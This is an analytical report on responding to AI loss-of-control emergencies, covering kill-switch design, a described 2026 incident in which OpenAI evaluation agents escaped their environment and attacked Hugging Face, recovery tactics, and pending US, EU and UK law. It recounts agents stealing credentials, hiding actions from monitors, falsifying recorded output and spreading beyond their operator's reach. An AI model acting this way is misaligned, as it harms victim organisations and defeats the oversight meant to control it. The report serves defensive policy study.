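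Disconnecting many sites at once could also harm people who have nothing to do with AI. When the 60 Virginia data centres disconnected from the grid in 2024, the grid operator PJM and the local utility had to act quickly to prevent widespread blackouts. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) reports that about 3,000 megawatts of data centre demand dropped off PJM's grid in seconds in 2026. In *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds*, Owens (2026) calls on regulators to address how data centres operate on the grid as well as what they cost. An emergency plan should probably call for disconnecting large sites in stages, if the incident allows it.

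Colgan and colleagues accept that a power cut is unlikely to work if an agent can move to new machines faster than people can detect it and issue an order. They also criticise current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system, because a decision achieves nothing if nobody can carry it out.

### Kill switches as targets

An emergency switch would be a valuable target for attackers, and governments could misuse it. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* describes a proposal for chips that regulators could disable remotely, and notes that they would be a "juicy target" for hackers. Castro (2024), in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, argued that such chips would be costly and would make users fear that the US government could shut down their computing unilaterally. CNAS (2024), a Washington think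 tank that supports research into controls on chips, describes an earlier security device with a built-in back door that gave officials access to private data.

The objection is strongest against a single switch for everything. A developer can instead give each account, service and data centre its own control, so that someone who steals one cannot stop the rest. The developer can also build a control that can only stop a system, and require separate keys to restart it, read its data or change the model. Someone who steals the stopping key can then cause an outage but not take over the system.

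The two-of-three rule can protect the keys as well. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of stealing any one key, and each keyholder has a 90% chance of answering within 15 minutes. With a single keyholder, those are the chances of a malicious shutdown and of a timely genuine one. If three people hold keys and any two can order a shutdown, the chance of a malicious one falls to about 0.7% and the chance of a timely genuine one rises to about 97%. Both figures assume that the keyholders don't share a weakness, such as the same compromised phone system.

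Some proposals would make chips stop unless somebody keeps authorising them. In the version HotHardware describes, each chip would hold a digital licence that a regulator might have to renew periodically. Shorter licences would stop chips sooner after the regulator stops renewing them, but would also make the renewal service a more attractive target. If licences expire at evenly spread times, chips would keep running for an average of 12 hours with 24-hour licences and 30 minutes with one-hour licences. But if attackers disabled the renewal service for three hours, every chip with a one-hour licence would stop, compared with about one in eight chips with 24-hour licences.

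A shutdown switch with no internet connection can't be attacked remotely. *Proposal for an Automatic AI Circuit Breaker System* (Rosenfeld, 2026) suggests offline mechanical circuit breakers that would trip automatically and cut power to the internet. Cutting off the internet would be far too drastic for most incidents. Simple offline breakers inside a data centre would be more practical, though somebody would still have to guard them, and tripping one would also stop harmless work on the same circuit.

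Attackers can also abuse an automatic shutdown switch without breaking into it. If certain messages always trigger it, anyone who learns what those messages are can send them on purpose. The safest automatic response to suspicious traffic is to stop only the session or agent involved. A wider shutdown should require evidence that a single customer cannot fabricate.

### Hospitals and other users who depend on the service

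Even a successful shutdown can cause a new emergency. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment study, that AI is becoming essential to energy, transport and communications. They expect AI to displace human labour gradually, leaving people fewer chances to step in or reverse course. AI in turn depends on power, water and telecommunications. If a utility used an AI service to manage its grid, shutting that service down could threaten the power supply of the data centre that hosts the fallback.

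*Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) advises organisations to plan for a shutdown whether or not Congress passes the bills that would require kill switches. Many of the precautions for a rollback also apply to a shutdown, but an older version of the same model won't help if the developer has to shut down its whole service. The fallback then has to be people, ordinary software or another company's model.

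Another company's model may not have enough capacity for everyone who needs to switch. Suppose one provider handles 40% of demand and shuts down, while a second handles 30% and has a fifth more capacity than it needs. The second provider can take on another 6 percentage points of demand, or 15% of the displaced work. Unless hospitals and utilities reserved capacity beforehand, they would have to compete for it with everyone else during the shutdown.

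Human staff can cover even less, so a hospital must decide which work to drop. Suppose it uses AI to draft 240 discharge summaries a day, and a doctor needs 20 minutes to write one unaided. Replacing the AI completely would take 80 hours of doctors' time a day. If only 30 of those patients need a summary urgently, doctors could write those in 10 hours. The hospital also needs access to patient records without the AI system, and staff who still remember how to do the work.

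Exempting hospitals from a shutdown would be risky. In the Brown scenario, the agent had already broken into hospital systems, so it could use any hospital accounts left active to keep operating. A graduated shutdown is a compromise. TechTarget advises technology executives to cover such interventions in their contracts with AI vendors. A contract could, for example, let the developer switch off an agent's tools and internet access immediately but keep a limited text service for a few hours so that clinical staff can finish urgent work. Advance notice would help hospitals prepare, but the developer may have to withhold it if the agent could read it.

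The disruption can also have political effects. A brief shutoff of leading US models strengthened Europe's desire for its own AI, according to *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026). Customers who move to a domestic provider or run a model on their own machines gain protection from a foreign shutdown, but they also increase the number of systems that the original developer cannot stop.

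## What can be done once a system is beyond its operator's reach?

A developer can shut down only the computers and accounts it controls. OpenAI reports that by the time it noticed the July 2026 attack, its agents had run code on Hugging Face's servers, stored stolen credentials and attack code in someone else's account at a file-storage company, and taken over a program belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. OpenAI could end its own runs, but other organisations had to deal with what the agents had left on their machines.

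The models themselves apparently stayed on OpenAI's computers. If the agents had copied a model's weights to machines elsewhere, those copies would have kept running after OpenAI ended its evaluations, and OpenAI would have needed other people to stop them.

### What the system still needs

Even a system without an operator needs somewhere to run, a way to reach other machines, and credentials to use them. It may also need money to rent computers or pay people. The entries in this table are inferences from the July incident and from how such companies normally work.

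| Need | Who can withdraw it | How | What could defeat the attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Cloud companies, data centres, owners of hijacked machines | Suspend the account, or wipe and rebuild the machine | Copies on machines whose owners suspect nothing |
| Network access | Internet carriers, hosting companies, websites that the system uses to pass messages | Close accounts and block traffic | The system moves to another ordinary website |
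| Credentials | The organisation that issued them | Cancel and replace them | Anyone with a stolen signing key can create new ones |
| Money | Banks, payment companies, cryptocurrency exchanges | Freeze accounts and refuse transfers | Stolen computing power costs nothing |

Cancelling the system's credentials is probably the best first step. The organisation that issued a password can cancel it without finding the system or knowing who runs it, and this usually interrupts other users only briefly. Staff also have to replace any key that can create new passwords, since agents used such a key to get back into OpenAI's package service on 19 July.

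Money mattered little in July because the agents ran on OpenAI's computers and used accounts whose passwords were already public. It would matter more in the Brown University scenario, where an agent collects payments disguised as consulting fees.

Gruetzemacher gives a more physical list of what an advanced AI system depends on: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electric power. He thinks a system needs all five to operate worldwide but may need fewer to survive in one region. The list suits a system that could maintain its own hardware, but in an incident like July's, responders would achieve more by cancelling credentials and closing accounts.

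### How Hugging Face expelled an intruder it could not identify

The agents spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its monitoring uses language models to separate real security signals from everyday noise, and it detected the intrusion by linking several signals. By Thursday 16 July, when the company published the disclosure, staff had closed the flaws that let the intruder in, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the affected credentials, called in outside investigators and reported the attack to law enforcement. Serious alerts now page someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed the response.

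Staff did all this without knowing who was behind the attack or which model the agents used. They would have taken much the same steps against a criminal gang.

Working out what had happened was harder. The log held more than 17,000 actions, some of them decoys, and Fortune (2026) reports that most had failed. Staff first tried to analyse the log with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards, which could not distinguish defenders from attackers, blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands.

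Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. AI agents then reconstructed the timeline and listed the stolen credentials in hours, work that the company says would usually take days. Because the model ran in-house, the credentials in the log never went to another company. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need it. It doesn't regard the incident as an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

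According to the security training organisation SANS, the agents had scattered pieces of benchmark code that looked just like real malware, so the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies without diagnosing it first.

Hugging Face learned the source of the attack only on 20 July, when OpenAI asked for help cancelling the stolen credentials and was told they no longer worked (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). The two companies then found that the same file-storage account appeared in both investigations.

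If Hugging Face had found the OpenAI hostname by the time OpenAI first got in touch on 17 July, and had shared it, OpenAI might have recognised its own server sooner, two days before agents took over one of its research clusters. But a victim has good reason to be careful about sending evidence to outsiders while the attacker is unknown.

### What to arrange before an emergency

In a 2025 study for the US research institute RAND, Somani and colleagues found that governments and companies had no common way to analyse or respond to a loss of control. Developers' safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalation, and there was no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. The researchers also warned that firewalls and malware detection, though essential, may not be enough.

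One paper recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. Developers should write escalation procedures, rehearse them and prepare containment measures that are fast and flexible. Governments should consider mandatory incident reporting, keep track of computing resources and protect employees who raise concerns.

Hugging Face did not need an agreed definition to clean its own machines. Agreed criteria matter more when one company asks another to act, because a cloud company asked to cut off a customer has to decide how much evidence is enough.

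RAND also tested how officials might handle a much worse case. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise run four times with 50 people in all, 17 of them current or former US officials. Participants played senior national security officials after a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the first round, nobody knew who was responsible. In the second, set a week later, players learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents, which had spread worldwide and begun taking over factories.

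The players' choices depended heavily on whom they blamed. They wanted to prepare for a military confrontation if China had launched the attack, but to work with China to lock down networks if a rogue AI had. They could hardly do both, so they put a high value on tracing attacks quickly. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. Hugging Face's first steps in July were of this kind.

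Players in the exercise doubted that the US government could shut down selected machines on a large scale. The government would depend on network owners for information and on AI companies for expertise, and many of the robots and vehicles might come from foreign manufacturers. The exercise shows what informed people thought they lacked, but it did not test how well they would trace a real attack, because the organisers told them the answer in the second round.

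Emergency contacts are the easiest thing to arrange. OpenAI and Hugging Face already did business with each other, but a hospital that finds an unfamiliar hostname in its logs at night may not know whom to call. A shared directory would need numbers that somebody answers at any hour, and regular test calls to check them. For incidents that cross borders, Chatham House suggests that international organisations prepare protocols they can activate without waiting for governments to agree. Its example is the Financial Stability Board, whose existing arrangements for crisis coordination could cover financial shocks caused by AI.

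Defenders need to do more than download a capable model in advance. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* warns them not to assume that their tools will work on real attack material, so they should test a model on such material. An organisation that cannot use a Chinese model, perhaps because of a government contract, has to find another one. Small organisations may not own computers that can run a large model, as one reader commented under Hugging Face's notice. Commercial providers could help by verifying defenders in advance and relaxing some safeguards for them, though attackers would then try to steal the defenders' accounts.

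Logs are harder to share. In July, Hugging Face, OpenAI, Modal and the file-storage company could each see part of what the agents had done. Hugging Face based its later, detailed timeline on logs that the agents had left in a code sandbox, an isolated space for running programs. If a sandbox's operator deletes logs after a day, investigators may lose the best record of an attack. Companies can agree beforehand how long to keep logs and what to hand over. They can remove customers' data and working passwords before sharing the logs, and should also keep a copy where agents cannot alter it.

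Companies that help also need legal protection. A cloud company that suspends a customer by mistake may lose the customer and face a lawsuit, while most of the benefit of a correct suspension goes to strangers, so the company has a reason to wait for proof. A contract could allow a short suspension after a credible report, and a law could protect companies that act or share logs in good faith. If that protection is too broad, cloud companies may become careless, or a business might file a false report to take a rival offline. Requiring the cloud company to produce evidence or restore service within a few hours would limit the damage from a wrongful suspension.

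### "Extremely costly" or "impossible"

Gruetzemacher recommends response plans only for emergencies in which regaining control would be possible but extremely costly. Where it would be impossible, he recommends preventive work on infrastructure, which might make regaining control possible, though still extremely costly. For example, robots could be built to stop unless equipment under human control keeps authorising them, and power stations could have shutdown controls that no hacker can override.

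He also sorts containment into three classes by how much it disrupts:

- Class 0 affects no more than a single data centre.
- Class 1 restricts infrastructure more widely, for example by disconnecting networks or closing groups of data centres.
- Class 2 shuts down critical infrastructure, including electric power, and could endanger billions of people.

Responders should move to a higher class only when the incident threatens roughly as much damage as containment at that class would cause. One of his Class 0 examples, published two months before the attack on Hugging Face, closely resembles it. In the example, an agent in a data centre uses previously unknown security flaws to attack outside networks. Staff detect it, end the run and move later evaluations somewhere more secure.

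Responders would struggle to tell a costly emergency from an impossible one while it was happening. Suppose a system has 1,000 copies on other people's machines and the number doubles every day, while responders find and remove a fraction r of the copies daily. Then

copies tomorrow = copies today × 2 × (1 − r)

Suppose 1,000 copies of a system are running beyond its operator's reach, and the number doubles every day. If responders remove 60% of the copies each day, about 107 are left after ten days. If they remove 40%, there are about 6,200. The first emergency is expensive and the second looks hopeless, but responders couldn't tell them apart on the first day, because they would know neither the true number of copies nor what fraction they were removing.

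The outcome also depends on preparation. Good contacts and legal cover could raise the removal rate from 40% to 60%, so the same system could be beyond recovery in one country and manageable in another. Gruetzemacher's argument for preventive work relies on this difference, but the difference also means that nobody can classify an emergency from the AI system alone.

Giving up on a recoverable case is worse than trying to recover a hopeless one, because responders lose everything they could have saved rather than wasting effort and perhaps causing needless disruption. Gruetzemacher describes a short period after a system escapes when it is capable but still depends on a few machines that people can identify. Responders would do best to use that time to withdraw computing power and credentials, and decide later whether the case is recoverable.

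His framework is therefore more useful for deciding what to build in advance than for directing a response. It leaves out detection and verification, and he accepts that the boundaries between the classes are unclear. The term "loss of control" also has no settled definition. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed 130 works on the subject and found that some definitions cover failures already happening in today's systems, while others seem to apply only to far more advanced AI.

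### Drastic global measures

If an AI system had spread worldwide and threatened human survival, a government might consider measures that would normally be unthinkable. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), another RAND study, examined three that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice, and found none of them reliable.

The most destructive option is to set off nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Ordinary buildings would weaken the pulse, and nobody could know how well this would work without trying it. The pulse would probably do enormous damage to the power and communications that people need, and other nuclear powers could mistake the detonations for the start of a war.

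Shutting down the internet would make it harder for copies of the system to spread and coordinate. But the internet was designed to survive the loss of many parts, and shutting it down would require control of companies around the world. A capable AI might also find routes that people do not normally use. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the system, and people would then have to remove it without using the internet to coordinate.

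Vermeer's last option is to release other AI programs, either to use up the computing power the rogue system needs or to find and delete its copies. This would cause less collateral damage than the other options, and the programs could use whole data centres while the rogue system had to steal its computing power. But nobody has built such programs, and one with enough freedom to defeat the rogue system might itself escape control. Gruetzemacher would use them only to clean up after containment, because they cannot immediately cut off a system's power or network.

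The less likely an internet shutdown is to work, the higher the chance of catastrophe must be to justify it. Suppose a shutdown would do 1% as much harm as the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. If it would work half the time, it is worth trying once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 2% (0.01 ÷ 0.5), but if it would work only one time in twenty, that chance must exceed 20%. Both thresholds should be higher if a failed shutdown also severely hampers the people trying to respond.

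Vermeer concludes that preventing such a crisis matters most, and that governments should plan together in advance so that they can act quickly at the local and national levels. That seems right, and it also favours less disruptive arrangements, because a government that can get a hundred cloud companies to suspend accounts within an hour is less likely to have to decide whether to shut down the internet.

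### Recovery

Once responders have contained a system, they still have to remove it, which Gruetzemacher calls threat neutralisation. The system may, for example, have left inactive copies on ordinary people's devices, with a program that restarts them when news reports suggest the emergency is over. The surest remedy is to replace every affected computer and network, but he doubts that anyone would do so except after a near-existential disaster.

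Ecologists have a method that could help responders estimate how much they have missed. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Suppose two teams search separately for leftover copies. One finds 40, the other finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The estimated total is

40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50

Together the two teams have found 46 different copies, so about four are probably still missing. This estimate assumes that the searches are independent and that every copy is equally easy to find. If some copies are hidden well enough to escape both teams, the true number is higher. Responders should therefore keep searching if the estimate of missing copies is above zero, but an estimate of zero missing copies doesn't prove that none remain.

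Rebuilding a machine removes an intruder but can also erase the evidence. OpenAI's staff set up a process to both preserve and remove the files that agents had left with the file-storage company. Those files contained the credentials that led OpenAI to Hugging Face. The news site The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings.

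Victims need to hear about an incident before all the facts are known. Hugging Face's first notice reported access to some internal datasets and credentials and said the company was still checking whether customers' data was affected. It also advised all users to replace their access tokens, a simple precaution that did not require knowing who was affected. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, considers this the right level of certainty for a first notice and points out that finding no bulk extraction in the logs does not prove that no data left. OpenAI's August report supports that caution by describing an agent downloading a large private benchmark file from a user's account, although SANS says that, according to Hugging Face, the agents took no user data.

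Before restarting, an organisation should at least close the way in, replace the credentials and make sure its monitoring would catch a repeat. When OpenAI restarted quickly in early July, agents still had another way out. It was much stricter after the attack, keeping ExploitGym off and requiring clearance before even lower-risk cyber evaluations could resume. OpenAI also removed the package service from the research environment where the agents had run, and required programs there to run inside isolated virtual machines.

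A victim may have to restart while the attacker is still active. Hugging Face had rebuilt its compromised machines by 16 July, but OpenAI did not begin stopping the ExploitGym runs until three days later. During those days, Hugging Face's protection against a second break-in depended on its own repairs.

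## Who may order an emergency action?

OpenAI stopped its ExploitGym runs in July 2026 because its own staff decided to. If they had refused, Hugging Face could have asked a court to intervene, but no US official had an AI-specific legal power to force OpenAI to act.

The law has to settle who must be told about an incident, who may order a developer to act, and who may act on the machines without the developer. As of December 2026, several US states have passed laws on reporting. In the United States, the power to order a shutdown has mostly been proposed rather than enacted, and acting on the machines without the developer depends on older laws not written for AI.

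### Reporting an incident

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an authority such as the police within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour limit but doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027.

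Congress has passed nothing comparable. Three House bills from the summer of 2026 would each create a federal duty to report.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Law, in force | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York RAISE Act | Law, in force from January 2027 | State government | 72 hours |
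| FRONTIER Act | Proposal | US Commerce Department | 72 hours, or 24 hours to law enforcement if lives are in imminent danger |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Proposal | US Commerce Department | 7 days |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposal | US Department of Homeland Security | 15 days |

The AI Incident Reporting Act would also give the Commerce Department 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious incidents, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu.

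The reporting rules in *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, are the most detailed of the three. The 72-hour reporting period would begin when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the developer could not wait to finish an investigation before reporting. Members of the public could also report incidents confidentially. Large developers would have to give the government three points of contact, which would help build the kind of emergency directory that Hugging Face lacked in July. LegiScan lists the bill as pending in a House committee.

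A report is of limited use if officials cannot ask questions about it. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis cross-posted from the Canary Institute's blog, points out that the bill requires a report to include only the date, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, and leaves anything more to later regulation. The bill also gives officials no power to demand documents or testimony, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act would let them issue subpoenas.

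According to the same analysis, the FRONTIER Act does not protect whistleblowers, although an earlier draft did. Employees like those who noticed the agents' messages in May could lose their jobs if they reported the messages to the government.

The analysis also argues that Congress should set up any investigating body by statute. The US government created the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 to investigate major cyber incidents, but did so without a statute. The Department of Homeland Security dissolved the board by memo in January 2025, while it was investigating a breach of telecom companies.

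### When would July's incident have been reportable?

Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack on Hugging Face caused neither. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The incident might have qualified under this provision, because ExploitGym tested hacking, not deception, and agents falsified some of their recorded output. But OpenAI could reasonably have replied that the falsifications METR's investigators noticed were small tests.

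The FRONTIER Act would count a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace* interprets this to include any model that breaks out of its test environment, which the developer would have to report within 72 hours. That interpretation would have covered July's incident. The paper argues that Congress should write it into the definition, because a developer could otherwise claim that it still had control as long as it could end the run.

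The deadline also depends on which discovery starts the clock. The table applies the three federal deadlines to three of OpenAI's discoveries.

| What OpenAI had found | 72 hours | 7 days | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message board and route through the network, 27 June | 30 June | 4 July | 12 July |
| Administrator-level compromise, 5 July | 8 July | 12 July | 20 July |
| Hugging Face credentials, 20 July | 23 July | 27 July | 4 August |

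Agents first broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, so only three of the nine deadlines fall before the attack. With a 15-day deadline, the government might not have heard about the incident until the attack was under way, even if OpenAI had recognised it in June. Under a broad definition, the reporting period could have started in late May, when staff noticed that agents had reached the internet without permission.

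An early report might not have stopped the attack. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff knew more than any official would have learned from a short form, and they thought the run could continue. A report would have helped most if the official who read it had asked what the agents were saying to each other.

### Orders to stop a model

Two bills in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) and the FRONTIER Act, would let a cabinet secretary order a developer to restrict or shut down a model. The details of the FRONTIER Act below come from the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) published by the Office of Rep. Trahan, one of its sponsors.

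| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | Secretary of Commerce |
| Trigger | A "covered incident" has occurred | An "imminent catastrophic risk" exists |
| How long an order lasts | No set limit | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one, renewable on a fresh finding |
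| First appeal | Petition to the Secretary within 48 hours. The order stays in force, and no answer within five days means refusal | Expedited hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order |
| Court review | Federal appeals court in Washington, if the company files within 60 days | Federal district court in Washington, then the appeals court |
| Maximum civil penalty for disobeying | $20 million a day | $10 million a day for each violation, and a wilful violation is a crime |

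A daily fine may not be enough to make a large company obey. A company that earns $10 billion a year from a model takes in about $27 million a day, so it might prefer to pay $20 million a day and keep the model running while it fights the order. Homeland Security could also ask the Attorney General to sue under the AI Kill Switch Act, and a lawsuit would probably matter more to the company than the fine.

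The AI Kill Switch Act has useful rules for what happens during and after a shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, tell users how the order affects them and confirm that it has complied. Officials would then check for themselves. The bill also directs Homeland Security to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model down or moving customers to an earlier version.

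If Congress passed both bills as written, they could conflict. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. In an emergency, a developer could therefore argue that Homeland Security had no authority to issue its order.

The Senate has made less progress. Republican senator John Kennedy proposed an AI Emergency Button Act that would require companies to build a kill switch but let them decide whether to use it. According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Kennedy tried to fast-track the bill by unanimous consent on 16 September, but fellow Republican Rand Paul objected. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John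 Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that two other Senate bills, from Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley, had no timetable for a vote either. Senate negotiators were also drafting a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

In November, three House members released an outline of a SAFE AI Act that includes emergency authority over models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* reports that an updated version of the FRONTIER Act would add civil penalties for near misses. The updated bill would also set a federal minimum for state AI laws, whereas the July version would have displaced the reporting and audit rules of California, New York and Illinois.

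The White House has relied on voluntary commitments, which cannot give an official the power to order a shutdown. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed, in an accord signed with President Trump on 29 September, to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

California may act before Congress does. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which cites AI agents working "at times independently and at times collectively" to defeat companies' security. Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order told state agencies to draft new safety rules and revived the idea of a kill switch from a bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. The recommendations followed on 18 November in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety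 framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, require companies to develop verified procedures for carrying one out, and let the state limit AI systems that design their own successors.

None of this is law yet. Newsom leaves office in January, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

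### Could officials have ordered OpenAI to stop?

Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, but the bill might not have covered it. The bill covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". To claim this exception, a company would argue that the incident happened during testing. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the incident "occurred during an internal evaluation".

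The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so Homeland Security could reasonably have replied that the environment was no longer controlled once agents were running code on Hugging Face's servers. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could have relied on that phrase instead.

An order also might not apply to the research model behind most of the attack. The bill covers companies that sell access to a powerful model and earn at least $500 million a year from it. OpenAI would presumably qualify because of its public models, but it never meant to release this one, so a court might have to decide whether an order could apply to a model that had no customers.

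Without the testing exception, July's incident would easily have met the trigger. Covered incidents include hiding actions from a monitor and pursuing a goal that the developer did not intend, and neither has to cause harm to count. A drafter could fix the exception by ending it as soon as a system affects anyone outside the test.

An order under the FRONTIER Act could cover internal use, so it could reach a research model, but the threshold for issuing one is much higher. The Secretary would have to find a present or impending risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The Secretary could act before the harm happened, but officials would have struggled to show a risk of that size from agents that were trying to get the answers to a benchmark.

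*Congress moves at tech pace* adds that the bill would require only one kind of referral that could lead to an emergency order. Outside verification organisations would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours, but only about five of the largest developers would have to use these organisations. When other developers report an incident, nobody would have to pass it on.

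### Acting without the developer

None of the US proposals would let officials switch off a model themselves. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security could inspect a site to check that a company had obeyed, but the company would still have to switch off the model. This works only if the company is willing and still controls the model.

US investigators have sometimes acted directly on other people's computers. In April 2021, the Justice Department announced that the FBI had removed malicious programs from hundreds of privately owned machines, with a court's permission but without first asking the owners. A similar warrant could let investigators delete code that agents had left behind. Using one against a running model would be harder, because investigators would have to find the model and convince a judge before it moved. The Brown University study found the same problem with cutting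 the power.

China's authorities have more scope to act directly. The country's Cybersecurity Law lets them temporarily limit network communications in a particular area during a major public security emergency, with approval from the State Council, China's cabinet. China also included AI risks in its revised national emergency response plan in 2025, alongside threats such as pandemics and cyberattacks. Including AI in the plan lets officials use existing chains of command, but does not define which AI incidents are serious enough to act on.

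### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Unlike US officials, the European Commission can enforce rules for general-purpose AI models. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has allowed it to demand documents, evaluate a model, and require a company to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

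Providers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents "without undue delay". The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, which include death, serious harm to health or property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025, sets deadlines of two to 15 days depending on the kind of harm, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. If OpenAI became aware of the breach on 20 July, its report would have been due by 25 July.

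That assumes the AI Act applied. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think this exempts evaluations like OpenAI's. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The attack did reach Hugging Face's real servers, but OpenAI never intended to test anything there, so it is a stretch to call the attack a real-world test. The exemption is also a weaker defence for GPT-5.6 Sol, which seems to have been on the market already.

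Even if the Commission wins this argument, its strongest remedies apply to models on the market. Withdrawing a model from sale in Europe would not stop a research model from running in an American data centre. The Commission could require a company to reduce the risk from such a model, but it would probably need to evaluate the model first, which would take too long to help on the first day of an emergency.

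The United Kingdom has no dedicated AI law, and its AI Security Institute has no statutory power to stop a model. However, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make regulations in an emergency. As in function-based response, the Act defines an emergency mainly by what it threatens, such as communications or supplies of food, water, energy and money, whatever the cause. Emergency regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones.

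The British law could therefore cover an AI failure that nobody had imagined, if its effects were severe enough. The July attack did not threaten any of those supplies, so it would not have met the law's test.

### Broad and narrow triggers

Legislators have to describe an emergency before they know what it will look like. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, published in the legal publication Lawfare, that it is still dangerously unclear who would use AI kill switches, what they would shut off and when that would be justified.

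Supporters of narrow triggers worry about mistakes and abuse. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software for analysing prescriptions. The AI Kill Switch Act covers only expensive models from large companies, but its definition of loss of control gives this concern some basis. The definition includes any case in which a deployed system pursues a goal its developer did not intend. Read literally, that includes a customer-service agent that learns to end difficult calls early to improve its ratings. The Secretary's response would have to be proportionate, but a company that disagreed with it would have to obey first and appeal afterwards.

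A politician could also use a vague power to punish a company or win a concession from it. The threat alone might be enough if the company makes most of its money from one model. The FRONTIER Act offers some protection by requiring the Secretary to justify an order and withdraw it when the risk has passed. However, *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the new official in charge of AI security would have no fixed term and no Senate confirmation. The official could therefore do little to resist political pressure.

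A government order can go further than intended. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department's export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cut off every user, though they covered only foreign nationals. Roll Call reports that the order came after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that the department lifted the controls later that month. Officials evidently did not need a new AI law to cut off a model, but they had to use a tool designed for exports, which fitted the problem badly.

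The case against narrow triggers is that they miss new kinds of failure. A threshold of 50 deaths in a single incident would exclude a chatbot that slowly harms thousands of users. The AI Kill Switch Act might cover that case, since its threshold of ten deaths does not require them to happen together. But officials could not use that threshold until ten people had died and they had shown that the model caused the deaths.

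Bureau of AI rightly objects that phrases such as "serious and immediate danger" depend on judgement and give an official nothing to measure. A numerical threshold would not solve the problem, because legislators can choose a sensible number only if they know roughly what kind of harm to expect. It would be better to name observable behaviour, such as entering another organisation's systems without permission, disabling a monitor or copying model weights. Such behaviour is specific enough for a court to check, and it can reveal a failure whose cause nobody understands.

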